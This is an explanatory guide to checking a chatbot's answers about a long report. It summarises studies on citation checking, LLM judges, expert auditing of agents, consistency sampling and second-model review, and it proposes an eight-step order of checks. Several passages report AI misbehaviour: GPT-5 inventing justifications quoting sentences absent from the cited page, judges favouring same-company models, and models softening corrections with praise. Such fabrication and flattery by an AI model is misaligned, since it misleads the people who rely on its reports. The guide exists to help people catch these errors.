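Under the stricter instructions, the model had to check that the page itself supports the claim and contains any quoted words. Suppose 20 citations out of 100 point to the wrong page. With the original instructions, GPT-5 would catch about 11 of these and wrongly flag 9 sound citations. With the stricter instructions, it would catch about 14 and wrongly flag 14 sound ones. The true catch rates may be a little higher than those in the table, because legal analysts who reviewed a sample disagreed with 12% to 16% of Verma's labels, and some pages labelled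 wrong may support the claim.

In one example, a brief quoted a ruling about misleading statements to investors, and Verma changed the cited page number to one for a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that does not appear on that page. It invented a justification for about two-thirds of the errors it missed, so when a model checks citations, its reasons need checking as much as its verdicts.

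Most of the altered passages contained a direct quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page, so a simple text search would have caught them. Searching for quotations first and using a judge for the rest therefore makes sense.

Judges may also favour certain models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers as the key for grading other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as right. To reduce this bias, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) averaged the scores of judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Giving the judge the source passage should also help, because it then needs to rely less on its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues,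 whose judge saw the quotations, found no sign of favouritism.

### DeepFact: experts alone and experts as auditors

In the DeepFact study (Huang and colleagues, March 2026), specialists working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims, to which the researchers already knew the answers. The main test set included 143 of these claims. The researchers created 120 of them by altering a real sentence to introduce a typical error, such as reversing cause and effect, crediting a finding to the wrong source or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were true, narrow statements with a clear source. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, although the specialists didn't know how many were false.

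The researchers then had an AI agent check the same claims. Where its verdict differed from the expert's, the expert compared the evidence on both sides and changed the verdict only if the agent's was stronger. After this first audit, the experts' accuracy rose to 80.4%. Two more rounds with better agents raised it to 85.3% and then 90.9%. The published percentages for the first audit correspond to these numbers of tests:

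| Expert at first | Agent | Expert after the audit | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The agent alone was right on 104 tests (73%), and the experts who audited it were right on 115. The experts accepted most of its good corrections and resisted most of its bad ones, but they fixed none of the 16 errors they shared with it.

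Part of the improvement may have come from rechecking the claims rather than from the agent, because no group of experts rechecked their work without one. The work was also slow, taking more than 400 hours for the 944 claims in the full collection, or an average of at least 25 minutes each. On the main test set, the experts spent about two-thirds of their time on the first round, without an agent, and the other third on the three audits.

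Huang and colleagues also compared automatic checkers, all running on GPT-4.1, on the 621 claims in the main test set:

| Checker | How it works | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Compares the claim with search snippets | 52.5% | Negligible |
| FIRE | Repeats the search until it is confident | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher | Searches in several steps and reads pages | 69.1% | $0.18 |
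| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | Asks detailed questions about each document | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | The same | 83.4% | $1.16 |

About 60% of these claims were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have done at least as well as the two cheapest checkers. GPT Researcher was not much more useful as a filter, because it accepted 99% of the supported claims but also roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones.

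The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own tool, because it proposed some of the corrections that the experts accepted into the answer key. However, it scored 82% and 85% on two older tests whose answers it had not influenced. It costs $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 100 claims would cost $116.

### Checkers on unfamiliar subjects

A checker that does well in one field may fail in another. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues tested nine systems on four sets of claims about biomedicine, climate science and general news (*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, August 2026). The system that did best on biomedical claims had a macro F1 of 0.70 on them, but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media.

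The most accurate system on those climate claims, at 62%, was a small model given no evidence. It had probably learned which wording tends to go with true and false claims. Evidence from a keyword search made the larger language models less accurate, because much of it was poor.

When the researchers replaced the search results with the correct evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. The test used versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, so newer models may perform better with bad search results. But the finding suggests giving the checker the relevant pages instead of leaving it to find them.

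### Asking the same question several times

If a model is guessing, its answer may change when someone asks again. The analyst can put the same question to the chatbot in ten new chats, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If eight answers give a leakage of 23%, one gives 26% and one gives 24%, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.64 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms.

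| Ten answers | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| 23% every time | 0 |
| 26% every time, from the wrong column | 0 |
| 23% eight times, 26% once, 24% once | 0.64 |
| 23% five times, 26% five times | 0.69 |
| Ten different figures | 2.30 |

A model that reads the wrong column every time gets the same perfect score as one that always reads the right column. The score also doesn't show whether one answer is much more common than the others, since ten answers split eight, one and one score almost the same as an even split, so it helps to read the answers themselves.

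Kuhn and colleagues introduced this method, called semantic entropy, in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues built on it in *Nature* in 2024. Earlier measures could count two wordings of the same answer as a disagreement, and *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes grouping answers by meaning as the solution. For long answers, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the method to one claim at a time, sorting 25 new answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

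Researchers usually report how well such a method works as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four small models science and trivia questions, then repeated each question 15 times. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that the models repeated every time. It can do worse than guessing on repeated errors because they have an entropy of zero, while some correct answers vary and so look more suspicious.

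Larger models made fewer errors that varied between repeats, but about as many that stayed the same, so checking for consistency may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Similarly, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one group of confident errors persisted through ten repeats. For answers to which two models assigned at least 95% probability, checking for consistency scored 0.52 and 0.54.

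Results on ordinary mixtures of errors vary widely. Semantic entropy scored 0.60 in *BEACON* (2026). In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), it scored 0.69 on one small model and 0.89 on another. A simple count of shared words scored 0.84 and 0.87 on the same two models. The differences between the two methods were within the margin of error, so when answers are short, the analyst can probably compare the answers by eye with little loss.

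Most of these experiments used short questions that models answered from memory. When a model answers from a document, some causes of error are likely to recur on every attempt, such as a search that always misses page 90. Different answers are therefore a good reason to check the report, but it is still worth checking when the answers agree.

### Asking a second model

A second model may make the same mistake as the first. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

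Agreement between two models is still some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each model gets 20% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 10%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared errors, they agree on a wrong answer for 6% of all questions and on the right one for 70%. About 8% of the answers they agree on are wrong, compared with 20% of the answers from either model alone. They disagree on the remaining 24% of questions, which the analyst has to settle by checking the report.

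Comparing two models' answers exposes more errors with some pairs of models than with others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs on difficult science questions. When at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 2% to 47% of the time, depending on the pair. Comparing answers would therefore have exposed 53% to 98% of these cases.

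Two models may give the same wrong answer less often on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, because there are more ways to be wrong. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a second model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that the first consistently got wrong.

A second model can also review a finished text. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That is not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, offered no advantage. Even the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors. Song couldn't verify all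 the records of the same-model reviews.

The wording of the request also matters. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models false statements. Most corrected them less often when the user asked for study resources or papers on the statement than when the user asked whether it was true. Across all requests for resources or papers, 65% of replies contained some correction, often a hedged one mixed with praise. In a study with 300 people, such ambiguous corrections could leave readers' mistaken beliefs in place. The analyst should therefore ask the second model "Does this passage support this statement?" rather than "Can you find sources for this statement?"

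### What people catch

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 members of the public to each check 15 AI answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw only an explanation by a language model.

Overall accuracy differed little between the groups, but it hides an important difference. From the published rates, it is possible to work out the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

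(acceptance rate − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 72% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 65% | about 19% | about 16% |
| Explanation by a model | 25 | 81% | 87% | about 60% | about 2% |

People who saw only the explanation were the fastest and just as confident as the others, but they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Showing people the three paragraphs also saved time, without leading them to accept so many wrong answers, although it made them reject more right ones. For answers that summarised or combined several points, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the explanation.

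This was a harsh test of explanations, because the prompt told the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong. The participants were also not professionals, and the articles were short. But the result fits several earlier studies cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), in which explanations made people agree with AI answers more often, whether or not the answers were right.

Explanations seem to do less harm when people can also see the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which participants could open two evidence passages for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. Explanations did not make these people rely too much on the model.

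The experts in DeepFact also resisted most of the agent's bad advice. They had the evidence, knew the subject, and had reached their own verdict before seeing the agent's. Any of these could explain why they did better than the public in the other trial, but nobody has tested them separately.

### An order of checks for one report

The analyst can start with the quick checks and keep the later ones for statements where an error would have serious consequences.

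| Step | When to do it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for a sentence from a given page, to confirm that the chatbot has the file | Always | Reasoned advice, based on tests with missing files |
| 2. Mark the statements that someone will act on | Always | Reasoned advice |
| 3. Ask for the exact words and page behind each marked statement, search for them, and compare every detail | Always | Trials of models' quotations, but not of users doing this check |
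| 4. Read the surrounding paragraphs, column headings, footnotes and definitions | If other people will rely on the answer | Reasoned advice, based on known errors |
| 5. Look up each reference, then find the supporting passage in it | If the references will appear in the analyst's own document | Trials of lookups, and of people checking answers against a source |
| 6. Put the question to a strong second model without showing it the first answer, and settle any disagreement from the report | If an error would be costly | Trials on exam questions and software, not on long reports |
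| 7. Give an LLM judge the remaining claims with their passages, and read the ones it rejects first | If there are too many claims to check by hand | Trials, which also show that it misses many subtle errors |
| 8. Have someone who knows the subject reach a verdict from the report, then compare it with the model's evidence | If the decision is hard to reverse | One trial of the whole procedure, none of the order alone |

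Repeating the question is optional. It may expose a guess, but it costs several more requests and can't clear an answer.

If the analyst only wants the leakage figure for a conversation, the first three steps are enough. In this case, that means finding 23% on page 112 and checking that it is in the 2024 column. For a board paper, the analyst should continue to step 5. People took 46 seconds per statement when checking against a short article. At that rate, 20 statements would take about 15 minutes, but checking them against a 150-page report will take longer. All eight steps are worth doing before the company commits money to the pressure plan.

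None of these steps is designed to find what the answer leaves out. For the recommendation on iron mains, the analyst can search the report for "pressure" together with words such as "except", "unless" and "exempt", and check the table of contents for sections that the chatbot never cited. This advice, too, is based only on reasoning, but a search for "exempt" would find the mention of the Northfield hospital on page 90.
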